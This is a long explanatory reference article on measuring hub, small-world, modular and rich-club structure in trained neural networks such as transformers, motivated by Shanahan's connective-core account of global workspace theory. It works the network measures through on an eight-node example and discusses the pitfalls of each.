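# Measuring hub, small-world and modular structure in artificial neural networks

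## What is a connective core, and why look for one in an AI system?

A connective core is a small set of nodes in a network that have many connections, link densely to one another, and carry information between parts of the network that otherwise have little contact. The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan developed the idea for animal brains in *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010) and *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012). Researchers have since applied the mathematics that neuroscientists use to study brain wiring to trained AI systems, so they can ask whether those systems have a connective core too.

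Connective cores are described using graph theory, in which a graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. On an airline map, the airports are nodes and the routes are edges. Edges can have directions and weights, such as the number of seats per day. Most airports have a handful of routes, but a few, called hubs, have a hundred or more. Airports in the same region often form a module, a group with many routes inside it and few leading out. A traveller going from a small northern airport to a small southern one flies to the northern hub, then to the southern hub, then to the destination. Three flights are enough for almost any journey, although hardly any pair of small airports has a direct route. The big hubs and the routes between them form the map's connective core.

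The map is probably also a small-world network. *Small-World Brain Networks Revisited* (Bassett and Bullmore, 2016) describes such networks as combining high clustering (a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other) with short paths between nodes. A network can have both properties without having a core, so finding small-world structure in an AI system doesn't show that it has a core. Shanahan's method for building a small-world network with no core is to create several dense modules, then add a few links between randomly chosen nodes in different modules. This shortens the paths without making any node a hub.

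### Shanahan's account

Shanahan started from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. Baars described the mind as many specialist processes, such as recognising faces or tying shoelaces, that run in parallel and compete to influence a shared workspace. Whatever wins the competition goes out to all the specialists at once, and then the next round begins. According to the theory, only processing that passes through the workspace is conscious.

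Shanahan illustrates the difference with a commuter who crosses Victoria Station in London on autopilot. He steers around a newspaper kiosk, apologises to someone he brushes against, and a minute later can report none of it. When he finds the Underground station shut, he notices the crowd, considers whether to wait, and remembers that he could work in a coffee shop. He has to combine perception, memory and planning to solve this problem, and he has no existing habit that links them.

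The 2012 article describes the difficulty as one of forming coalitions between processes that have never combined before. Its main example is Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to get a bucket out of a tube. On Shanahan's reading, Betty's brain combined experience of bending things with experience of using tools to get food, which it had not associated before. Directly wiring together all the processes that might one day need each other would take an impractical number of connections, since a thousand processes form 499,500 pairs. If each process instead has one link into a shared core and one link out, two thousand links are enough, plus those inside the core.

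In this account, the core has three functions. It broadcasts, so a stimulus that reaches it can activate processes all over the brain, and each process determines its own relevance. It also couples processes by giving any two of them an indirect route to each other. Finally, because its capacity is limited, coalitions of processes compete for access to it. Shanahan proposes that the winning coalition excludes the others until it breaks up and another takes over, unlike in a telephone network, which shares limited capacity fairly. Many parallel processes thus produce a sequence of single brain-wide states.

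Not every hub belongs to the core. Shanahan separates connector hubs, which many paths between modules pass through, from provincial hubs, which tie together the parts of one module. The core consists of the connector hubs and the edges among them. (For weighted networks the 2010 book also admits any node with a strong enough link to a hub, so the exact membership depends on where the analyst sets the threshold.)

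The human brain seems to have something close to this. Van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011), in *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, used diffusion imaging to trace the white-matter connections among 82 brain regions in 21 healthy people. They found a rich club of 12 hub regions, which had more connections to each other than their degrees alone would predict. At least one of the 12 lay on 89% of the shortest paths between other regions, compared with 32% for random sets of 12 regions. This comparison somewhat overstates the club's importance, since a random set contains mostly regions with fewer connections. Their simulated attack is stronger evidence. Deleting every link inside the club cut the network's global efficiency (roughly, how short its paths are) by 18%. Deleting the same total weight of links elsewhere cut it by about 5% at most, even when those links ran from the same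 hubs to regions outside the club. The club is still not quite Shanahan's core, because two of its members, the thalamus and the putamen, were classified as provincial hubs. Shanahan and colleagues (2013), in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, found a core of five interconnected hubs in the pigeon, although bird brains are organised very differently.

### Four tests

Shanahan did not write a checklist for AI systems. The four tests below are this reference's reading of his account, in a form that one can apply to a trained network:

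1. A few nodes hold a disproportionate share of the connections.
2. These nodes connect to each other more than chance would predict.
3. Their connections reach across modules.
4. They carry varied content between processes, and removing them impairs that exchange.

A network can pass any one of the first three tests and fail the others. An airline map with two enormous hubs and no flight between them has concentrated connections but no interlinked core. Nodes with many connections will often connect to each other simply because they have so many, so test 2 should define "chance" using random graphs in which every node keeps its own number of connections. Test 3 excludes provincial hubs of any size. It also fits how neuroscientists use the idea. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* lists central hubs with connections to all the major categories of local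 processor among the diagnostic features of a workspace.

Test 4 is the hardest to pass, and probably the most important. It comes from Shanahan's notion of information, in which one process informs another only if it can send a variety of signals and the receiver responds differently to different ones. A node that always sends the same signal to everything may strongly influence a network without informing any part of it. Similarly, a fuel depot that supplies every airport has more connections than any airport, and closing it would ground every plane, but passengers don't travel through it.

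A collapse in performance after researchers remove a node is weak evidence for a connective core. Better evidence would be that the specialised parts still do their own work after the removal, but the network can no longer combine their results. Removing part of a core also need not cause total collapse. Shanahan notes that damage to parts of the brain's core is not always catastrophic, because there are typically several routes between any two nodes.

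### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand entries long in a large model. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and then converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. To write text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

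A layer usually has two parts. The attention part contains several attention heads. For each token position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones. The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to mix information from those positions. Only attention moves information from one token position to another.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. In the simplest version, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a non-linear function to it. The result determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the vector.

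Neither part replaces the vectors it receives. Each adds its output to them. If $X$ stands for the vectors at all positions, a typical layer computes (leaving out some rescaling)

$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attention}(X), \qquad X'' = X' + \mathrm{MLP}(X').$$

The residual stream is the running total at each position. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a neuron in layer 30 can use information that an attention head in layer 3 added, with no dedicated connection between the two.

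Many recent models have mixture-of-experts layers. These replace the single MLP block with a set of MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The model can then have a very large number of weights but use only a fraction of them on each token.

The numbers inside these parts are either weights or activations. Weights are the connection strengths learned during training, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the values the model computes for each input. Researchers build graphs from either kind, and the resulting graphs can look quite different.

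### Reasons to look, and reasons to doubt

It makes some sense to look for this brain structure in software, because the idea of a workspace came from software. Baars was inspired by blackboard architectures, AI programs in which specialized processes write partial results to a shared store and read each other's results. Shanahan first described the connective core in terms of connectivity and dynamics alone, then mapped it onto biology, because he wanted a theory that would cover octopuses, crows and, in principle, an intelligent robot.

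AI systems are also easier to experiment on than brains. Anyone with access to a model's weights can read them all, delete any unit and run the same input again. Researchers can therefore carry out the removal that test 4 calls for and observe what the system then does, whereas van den Heuvel and Sporns could only simulate their attack on a map of the brain's wiring.

But there are decent reasons to expect that a transformer would not develop a core of hub units. A core saves wiring, but a transformer's residual stream already gives every component a channel to every later layer. Whether some part of that stream could itself be the core is a separate question. Ordinary training also doesn't penalize long-range connections. In brains, wiring takes up space and energy, and Shanahan allows that these demands may at first have done more than any cognitive advantage to produce the brain's core.

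The residual stream also makes a transformer's structure a poorer guide to information flow than a brain's. Shanahan contrasts the brain with the Internet. A brain region needs a direct connection to influence another region directly, so brain wiring is good evidence of where influence flows. Packets can take many routes across the Internet, so its cables are poor evidence of who is exchanging information with whom. A transformer is arguably more like the Internet, because almost any early component can reach almost any later one, and which of them actually exchange information depends on the weights and the input.

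### Why a core would not establish consciousness

Even if a model had a few densely interlinked hubs that reached across its modules, they would fall far short of a workspace. Van den Heuvel and Sporns point out that power grids also have strong rich clubs, because a grid has to spread the load of one station over others. Shanahan calls a connective core a prerequisite for sophisticated animal cognition but "no guarantee" of it.

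The main thing this structure leaves out is dynamics. A workspace in Shanahan's sense needs coalitions that form, compete for the core, hold it briefly, broadcast and break up. None of the four tests covers this competition for limited capacity, so a network could pass all of them and have a core without having a workspace. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, define the workspace as a "functional hub" and observe that the cortex and thalamus contain many anatomical hubs, while a conscious percept is unitary. Counting hubs will not show which of them, if any, function as a workspace.

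A standard transformer is also poorly suited to these dynamics. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a unit in a late layer cannot broadcast to the layers before it. It can affect them only through the token the model produces, which enters the first layer on the next pass. A brain also stays active in sleep and even under anaesthesia, whereas Shanahan remarks in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity* that a conversational agent built on a language model is completely dormant when nobody is giving it input.

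One of Shanahan's own models casts some doubt on whether a connective core is necessary. In 2010 he simulated coupled oscillators with modular, small-world connections and, as his 2012 article acknowledges, no connective core. Coalitions of oscillators still formed and broke up, and he later described the result as showing the dynamical signature of consciousness according to his version of the theory. The model has no specialist processes that exchange information, so it hardly refutes the claim that sophisticated cognition needs a core. Hubs alone would not demonstrate workspace-like dynamics in an AI system, and this model means that a system without hubs could still have such dynamics.

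All of this also depends on global workspace theory being right about consciousness, which remains in dispute. Shanahan endorsed the theory's central tenets only provisionally in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, and argued there that the theory alone is not a complete account of the conscious subject.

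## How are hubs, small-world structure, modules and rich clubs calculated?

The first three tests of a connective core each have a standard measure in network science. Degree and strength show whether a few nodes hold most of the connections, the rich-club coefficient shows whether those nodes link to each other, and the participation coefficient shows whether their links reach across modules. Clustering, path length and modularity describe the rest of the graph. All of these measures can give misleading scores, and we can see how in a graph small enough to work out by hand.

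Consider an example graph with eight nodes in two groups of four, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. Every node has an edge to the other three in its group, which makes six edges per group, and a single bridge edge joins A4 to B4. The graph has 13 of 28 possible edges, a density of 0.46.

### Degree and strength

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 if not, and let $w_{ij}$ be the edge's weight. Then node $i$ has degree and strength

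$$k_i=\sum_j a_{ij}, \qquad s_i=\sum_j w_{ij}.$$

The two bridging nodes, A4 and B4, are the closest to being hubs in this graph because they have degree 4, while the other six nodes have degree 3.

Neither measure depends on where a node's edges lead, and the two can identify different hubs. Colizza, Flammini and colleagues describe such a case on the Internet in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*. The networks with the most connections mostly serve their own regions, while the backbone consists of fairly few links that carry a lot of traffic.

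### Clustering, path length and efficiency

If node $i$ has $k_i$ neighbours with $e_i$ edges among them, its clustering coefficient is

$$c_i=\frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}.$$

A1's three neighbours are all linked to each other, so A1 scores 1. A4's four neighbours form six pairs, and only the three pairs inside group A are linked, so A4 scores 0.5. The average over the graph is $(6\times1+2\times0.5)/8=0.875$.

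The two nodes that keep the graph connected have the lowest clustering, which is typical of nodes whose neighbours are in different modules. We can therefore learn little about a core from a high average clustering. The average also depends heavily on density. In a random graph, two neighbours of a node are about as likely to share an edge as any other pair, so clustering roughly equals density. A random graph with this many nodes and edges would have an average clustering of about 0.46.

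Path length averages the distance $d_{ij}$, the number of steps on the shortest route, over all pairs of the $N$ nodes:

$$L=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}d_{ij}.$$

Here 13 pairs are one step apart, six are two steps apart and nine are three steps apart, so $L=52/28=1.86$. For weighted graphs, analysts usually set the length of an edge to $1/w_{ij}$, so that strong connections count as short.

Without the bridge, the distance between the groups is infinite and $L$ has no usable value. Global efficiency, which *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks* proposes as a replacement, avoids this by averaging the inverse of distance:

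$$E=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}.$$

A pair with no route between them contributes zero to efficiency. The eight-node graph has $E=(13+6/2+9/3)/28=0.68$. Deleting the bridge lowers it to $12/28=0.43$, a fall of only 37% even though the two groups are now completely disconnected. Direct neighbours dominate the average, so efficiency can understate the damage when a connector fails. Both path length and efficiency also assume that signals take the shortest route, which the graph does not guarantee.

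### Degree-preserving rewiring

These measures are hard to interpret without a null model. The simplest is an Erdős–Rényi graph, which has the same number of nodes and edges as the network being studied, but with the edges placed at random. It has no large hubs, so comparing the network with it cannot separate the effect of having hubs from the effect of how they are wired.

Degree-preserving rewiring tests whether a network's node degrees alone can explain its structure. A program picks two edges at random and exchanges two of their ends, for example replacing A1–A2 and B1–B2 with A1–B2 and B1–A2. It rejects any swap that would join a node to itself or duplicate an existing edge. Many swaps randomize the connections but leave every node's degree unchanged. The analyst makes a large number of these graphs and checks where the real network's measurement falls among theirs.

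A single swap has a large effect in a graph this small. The one just described lowers average clustering from 0.875 to 0.42 and path length from 1.86 to 1.64.

Rewiring keeps every node's degree, so the rewired graphs have the same hubs as the original network and can't show whether it has more hubs than chance would produce. Testing that requires a different comparison, such as an Erdős–Rényi graph or, for an AI system, the same network before training.

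### The small-world ratio and small-world propensity

Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, combined clustering and path length into one score, which later authors usually write as

$$\sigma=\frac{C/C_{\mathrm{rand}}}{L/L_{\mathrm{rand}}},$$

where $C$ is average clustering and the subscript marks the values for random graphs. On their definition, a network is a small world if the ratio is greater than 1.

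The small-world criterion is easy to meet. Even the eight-node graph, which is two cliques (fully connected groups) joined by one edge, meets it. Its clustering is about 1.9 times the random value. No graph with eight nodes and 13 edges can have a mean path length below $43/28=1.54$, so the denominator of $\sigma$ is at most 1.21 and $\sigma$ is at least 1.5.

The ratio $\sigma$ can also be high when paths are long, because very high clustering makes up for them. For example, suppose 30 cliques of five nodes are arranged in a ring, with one edge between each clique and the next, attached at different nodes. Average clustering is 0.84, against about 0.03 in a random graph of the same size, and the average path is nearly 16 steps, against about 3.5. The paths are more than four times as long as in the random graph, which is too long for a small world, but $\sigma$ is still about 6.

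High density causes the opposite problem. Bassett and Bullmore report that a map of the macaque's visual cortex has 66% of all possible connections. A random graph that dense also has high clustering and short paths, so $\sigma$ for the macaque is only 1.21. Discarding the network's weaker connections before the calculation raises $\sigma$, so values from graphs of different density are hard to compare.

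Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2015), in *Small-World Propensity in Weighted, Real-World Networks*, proposed a score that addresses both problems. It uses a lattice as a second comparison graph. In a lattice each node links only to those nearest it, which gives high clustering and long paths. Small-world propensity is

$$\phi=1-\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_C^2+\Delta_L^2}{2}},\qquad \Delta_C=\frac{C_{\mathrm{latt}}-C}{C_{\mathrm{latt}}-C_{\mathrm{rand}}},\qquad \Delta_L=\frac{L-L_{\mathrm{rand}}}{L_{\mathrm{latt}}-L_{\mathrm{rand}}}.$$

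A network scores 1 if it is as clustered as the lattice and its paths are as short as the random graph's. Long paths now lower the score however clustered the network is, and the ring of cliques scores poorly because its paths are nearly as long as a lattice's. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, a standard example of a small world, scored lowest of the five brain networks that Muldoon and colleagues examined. Its paths are short, but its clustering is well below a lattice's.

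Small-world propensity has no natural cut-off. Muldoon and colleagues chose 0.6 as a practical reference value, while Bassett and Bullmore accept anything above 0.4. The weighted macaque network scores 0.574, so it counts as a small world only under the 0.4 threshold. The weighted version also builds its lattice by giving the strongest edges to the nearest nodes. That suits brains, where nearby regions tend to have stronger connections, but the units of an AI model have no comparable physical distance between them.

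### Modularity

Modularity, written $Q$, scores a particular division of a graph into modules:

$$Q=\sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L_E}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L_E}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $L_E$ is the total number of edges, $l_s$ is the number inside module $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. The squared term is the expected share of edges inside the module if edges were placed at random and every node kept its degree. In the example, each group has six internal edges and a total degree of 13, so $Q=2\,(6/13-1/4)=0.42$. Putting all eight nodes in one module gives $Q=0$.

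Algorithms find modules by searching for the division with the highest $Q$. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large graphs. Programs therefore compute a good approximation, and two runs may return different modules.

Searching for the division of a network with the highest modularity, $Q$, can produce a high score even when the network is random. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered a random graph of 200 nodes with an average of four edges each. A typical division into seven modules puts about eight edges inside each module, but there are so many possible divisions that one usually puts about 36 inside each, giving a $Q$ of around 0.5. *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021) cites a proof that random graphs in which every node has three edges almost always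 have a $Q$ above two thirds. The same article gives a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for real networks. A $Q$ of 0.5 is therefore evidence of modules only if the same search finds lower scores on randomised graphs.

$Q$ also misses small modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, proved that the size of the smallest module it can detect grows with the number of edges in the whole network. In their example, the same ring of 30 cliques, treating each clique as a module gives $Q = 0.876$, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives $Q = 0.888$. Similarly, if the eight-node graph becomes part of a larger network, with one extra edge connecting each group to the rest, merging A with B raises $Q$ once the whole network has more than 98 edges, although nothing inside either group has changed.

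Noise makes this worse. A few false edges between two small groups can be enough to merge them, according to the review *Community detection in graphs* (2009). Other scores help somewhat. The Constant Potts Model is free of the resolution limit under one published definition, but *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) argues that this definition is too weak. A method that returned each connected piece of a graph as one module would satisfy the definition, yet it would treat the whole ring of cliques as a single module.

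### Connector hubs and provincial hubs

The participation coefficient measures how evenly a node spreads its edges over modules. Guimerà and Amaral, in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, define it as

$$P_i=1-\sum_s\left(\frac{\kappa_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\kappa_{is}$ is the number of edges from node $i$ to module $s$. A4 has three edges to its own group and one to the other, so $P=1-(3/4)^2-(1/4)^2=0.375$, and B4 has the same score. The other six nodes score 0.

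Participation doesn't measure how many edges a node has. A node with only two edges, one to each of two modules, scores 0.5, which is higher than A4, but it is not a hub. Guimerà and Amaral therefore identify hubs separately, by counting a node's edges inside its own module and calculating how many standard deviations this count is above the module's average. Nodes at 2.5 or more are hubs. A hub is provincial if $P$ is at most 0.30, a connector if it is between 0.30 and 0.75, and "kinless" above that. They describe these boundaries as heuristic.

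To see why degree can't distinguish a connector from a provincial hub, attach two new nodes to A1 and to nothing else. A1 now has degree 5, the highest in the graph, but all its edges stay in group A, so its participation is 0. Deleting A1 cuts off the two new nodes and leaves every other pair connected. Deleting A4, which has fewer edges, separates group A from group B. (Neither is a hub by Guimerà and Amaral's rule, since no node in so small a module can be 2.5 standard deviations above the average.)

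Guimerà and Amaral found a biological parallel in the metabolic networks of twelve organisms. Species were more likely to share the chemicals that link modules, called connectors, than the provincial hubs, even though those hubs have many more connections. Guimerà and Amaral suggest that other pathways in the same module can often replace a lost provincial hub, while a lost connector may have no substitute.

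Participation scores are calculated from the modules, so any mistake in the modules affects them. If A4 is in that larger network and maximizing $Q$ has merged the two groups, all four of its edges fall inside one module. Its score drops from 0.375 to 0, and it is no longer identified as a connector. The number of modules also limits the score, which cannot exceed 0.5 when there are only two.

### The rich-club coefficient

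For each degree $k$, let $N_{>k}$ be the number of nodes with more than $k$ edges and $E_{>k}$ the number of edges among them. The rich-club coefficient is the density of that group:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{rc}}(k)=\frac{2E_{>k}}{N_{>k}(N_{>k}-1)}.$$

Most papers write the rich-club coefficient as plain $\phi$, the symbol used above for small-world propensity. In the example, only A4 and B4 have more than three edges. They share an edge, so the density of their club is 1, the highest possible value, compared with 0.46 for the whole graph.

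Some early work treated a dense club, or a coefficient that rises with $k$, as a sufficient sign of a rich club. Colizza and colleagues showed that it rises even in Erdős–Rényi graphs, so they divide it by its average value in degree-preserving rewired graphs, typically a thousand of them, according to *Generalized Rich-Club Ordering in Networks* (2018):

$$\rho(k)=\frac{\phi_{\mathrm{rc}}(k)}{\phi_{\mathrm{rc,rand}}(k)}.$$

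A value above 1 indicates a rich club. By this standard, a network of scientific collaborators had a rich club, but the Internet and a network of yeast proteins did not. Earlier work had claimed that the Internet had one. The hubs in the yeast network seem to coordinate separate functions.

The usual rough estimate of the chance that two nodes share an edge is the product of their degrees divided by twice the number of edges. For A4 and B4 this is $16/26=0.62$, so their density of 1 gives a $\rho$ of about 1.6. Although this is above 1, it is weak evidence of a rich club, because the density of a pair can only be 0 or 1, and a random graph with these degrees would join the two more often than not. In a graph this small, one can count the cases exactly. Of the 15,740 ways to wire eight labelled nodes with these degrees, 11,060 (70%) join A4 and B4. The human brain's club of 12 regions has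 66 possible links, so its density is much less likely to arise by chance.

For weighted graphs, Colizza and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the club members' total strength that comes from edges between members. If every edge has weight 1, A4 and B4 score only $2/8=0.25$, because three quarters of their strength comes from edges to their own groups. Colizza and colleagues add that the right null model is harder to define for weighted graphs, since weights and degrees tend to depend on each other.

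### Core-periphery fit

Borgatti and Everett (1999), in *Models of core/periphery structures*, compare the graph with an ideal pattern. In the simplest version, core nodes link to every other node and peripheral nodes never link to each other. The fit is the correlation, over all pairs of nodes, between the edges that exist and the edges in the ideal pattern. The version they recommend ignores pairs with one node in the core and one in the periphery, so the fit depends only on how dense the core is and how sparse the periphery is.

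The choice of pattern can change the result substantially. For citations among social work journals, the fit was 0.54 with the simple pattern and 0.86 with the recommended one. For the eight-node graph with A4 and B4 as the core, the fits are 0.14 and 0.29, respectively. The recommended pattern fits that graph best, at 0.37, when the core is instead three nodes from one group, including that group's bridging node, so a dense core can lie within a single module.

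Shuffling the node labels gives a fair significance test if a researcher names the core in advance. Borgatti and Everett used it to test whether the males in a troop of monkeys formed the core of its interactions, and found no significant evidence that they did. The test fails if a program chose the core by searching for the best fit, because, as they point out, the result would then always be significant. It is fairer to run the same search on randomised graphs and compare the results.

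Degree-preserving rewiring is a poor way to make the comparison graphs when the hubs are very large. *Generalized Rich-Club Ordering in Networks* notes that the rewired graphs can have nearly the same rich-club coefficient as the original. The extreme case is Borgatti and Everett's simple ideal pattern, in which a perfect core links to everything. Every swap would duplicate an existing edge, so no rewiring is possible, $\rho$ is exactly 1, and the core fails the rich-club test.

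## What should count as a node and a connection in a trained network?

Researchers have to choose what counts as a node and an edge in a transformer, because it has no single wiring diagram equivalent to a map of the brain's white matter. A hub means something different under each choice.

| Graph | Nodes | What an edge means | What a hub would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Neurons | One neuron's output has a large effect on another's input | A neuron with many strong connections |
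| Composition scores | Attention heads | A later head reads the directions that an earlier head writes to | A head that many later heads can read, or that can read many earlier ones |
| Attention | Tokens | A head copies information from one token position to another | A token that many others attend to |
| Activation similarity | Neurons or heads | Two units' activations rise and fall together | A unit whose activity resembles that of many others |
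| Causal circuit | Heads, neurons or MLP blocks | Blocking the connection changes the model's output on a task | A component that many of the task's important routes pass through |
| Expert routing | Experts | The router picks both experts for the same token | An expert that works alongside many others |

Weights and composition scores describe the connections between components. Activation similarity shows which components are active together, which can happen without any connection between them if both respond to the same input. Building a causal graph requires removing a connection and measuring how the receiving component changes. Only the causal graph bears directly on test 4, the exchange of varied content between processes.

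### Graphs from weights

No weight directly connects neurons in different MLP blocks of a transformer, because they interact through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) instead connects layers by "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. This product measures how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads.

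Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured the connection between two neurons as the cosine between the pattern that one writes and the pattern that the other reads. The study covered the 620 million eligible pairs in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. It found 140,927 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, compared with about 14 expected by chance. These connections also predict to some extent which neurons have correlated activity. On ordinary text, pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

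For attention heads, the equivalent is the composition score:

$$C=\frac{\lVert W_{\mathrm{read}}W_{\mathrm{write}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\mathrm{read}}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{write}}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the later head is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes most strongly. Each pair of heads gets three scores, because a head reads the residual stream in three ways. Its queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there.

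A high composition score means that the weights allow two heads to communicate, though they may rarely do so. Heads can also communicate despite a low score. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that heads known to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than random heads. Splitting each head's matrices into components and scoring those separately worked much better, recovering almost all of a known circuit in GPT-2 small. The overall score had therefore probably been averaging a few narrow channels with many irrelevant ones.

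A head's apparent role as a hub in these graphs may also partly reflect information that the residual stream carries without it. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that one head in GPT-2 small, L4H7, could read from many earlier heads and write to many later ones. L4H7 attends mostly to its own position, so it mostly reads from and writes to the residual stream at the same position. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the residual stream can carry information forward by itself, and that they haven't separated the head's contribution from the stream's.

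### Graphs from running the model

An attention graph can have a hub even if attention is spread evenly. Suppose that, in one head, each token divides one unit of attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token receives $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{1000}\approx7.5$ units and the last receives 0.001, while the average is 1. The fair comparison is therefore a random graph in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

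A heavily attended token may also contribute very little. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches their query, and that the value vector there is small. They multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector to measure how much the head moves from each token.

Causal circuits are the most direct evidence of information flow. Two components in a circuit are connected if blocking or replacing the signal between them changes the output by more than some cutoff. But each circuit is specific to a task, so a hub in the circuit for completing a sentence with the right name might do nothing in arithmetic. To find a core, researchers would have to combine circuits from many tasks and check whether the same components keep appearing.

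In a graph that connects experts when they process the same token, the routing rule itself can create clustering. If a router picks eight experts for each token, every token puts an edge between all 28 pairs of them, which makes 56 triangles. If it picks two, a single token adds one edge and no triangles. A difference in clustering between two such models could therefore mostly reflect how many experts each router picks.

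### Layers that forbid or force triangles

In a plain network where each layer sends output only to the next, average clustering is zero, whatever training does to the weights. Clustering depends on triangles, which are sets of three neurons that all share edges with each other. Among any three neurons in this network, at least two are in the same layer or at least two layers apart, so they have no edge between them.

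Rewiring can't rescue the comparison. If the swaps respect the layers, the random graphs also have zero clustering and the ratio is zero divided by zero. If the swaps ignore the layers, they create edges that the architecture forbids, and the real network will look less clustered than chance. Path length has a similar problem, because neurons in the first and last of 12 layers are at least 11 steps apart. (A relational graph, in which one node stands for a group of neurons in every layer, can have triangles.)

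Transformers have the opposite problem, since the residual stream links every layer to every later one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Of its 10,296 pairs of heads, 9,504 are in different layers, and the earlier head in each of those pairs can pass information to the later one. If each of those pairs counts as an edge, the graph's density and clustering coefficient are both 0.92, and no two heads are more than two steps apart. These values are the same before training, so only the strengths of the edges can reflect what the model learned.

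A head's layer also affects whether it looks like a hub. In GPT-2 small, 132 other heads can read the output of a head in the first layer, but none can read the output of a head in the last. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't correct their hub scores for this. They considered dividing by the number of candidate heads, but decided against it because it inflated the scores of early heads. Wang compares each edge only with edges of the same type that span the same number of layers.

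### Changes that leave the model's behaviour alone

Several kinds of changes to a network's weights leave the function it computes unchanged. If such a change alters a graph measure, the measure depends at least partly on the particular weights used to represent that function.

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, changes the graph's labels but not its structure. The order of neurons matters only if someone tries to match neurons between two models by index.

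Rescaling is a more serious problem. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. But if the incoming and outgoing weights each added up to 5, the neuron's strength, the sum of all those weights, rises from 10 to 50.5, which could make it the biggest hub in the layer.

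Composition scores avoid this problem because they divide by the size of each matrix, but they still change when some directions of the residual stream are stretched more than others. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the scores changed substantially after a standard procedure for simplifying a model's weights. They propose a different score, the projection kernel, which measures how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from, regardless of how strongly either head uses them.

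The two scores mostly agree on the ranking of head pairs in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs that are high on at least one score would by itself lower the correlation somewhat. But the 20 strongest edges on each score also make visibly different diagrams, and a graph that keeps only strong edges is built from these pairs.

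One can also rotate the residual stream, mixing all the coordinates of its vectors together, as long as every layer reads and writes in the new coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) applied random rotations to a model with about 200 million parameters. The loss changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

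Rotating the coordinates leaves composition scores unchanged, because the written and read directions turn together, but it changes graphs whose nodes are individual coordinates. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs of this kind, with 768 nodes per layer in one small model and edges that represent the correlations between them. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. Their correlation is therefore 0.6, so the graph gains a strong edge even though the model's behavior is exactly the same.

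Training doesn't choose coordinates at random, but that doesn't show that they matter to the model. In the 2023 experiments, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates, and a random rotation spread them out. The suspected cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts the step size of each weight separately. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameters, so it depends on the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained a model in which every layer used its own rotated coordinates, and it learned just as well with almost none of the extreme values. A hub among coordinates might therefore be a by-product of the optimiser that the model doesn't need.

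### Extra triangles in correlation graphs

Defining edges by activation similarity produces a functional graph, whose edges are statistical rather than physical. The main difficulty is that indirect connections can look direct. For example, if brain region A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C will often appear connected as well (lecture slides, US National Institute of Mental Health, 2016).

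Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, B and C also have a correlation of 0.8, and A and C are related only through B. The correlation between A and C is then $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. A researcher who keeps correlations above 0.6 will connect A and C, drawing a triangle where the real system has a chain. Even if some other influence pushes A and C in opposite directions, their correlation cannot fall below $2\times0.8^2-1=0.28$.

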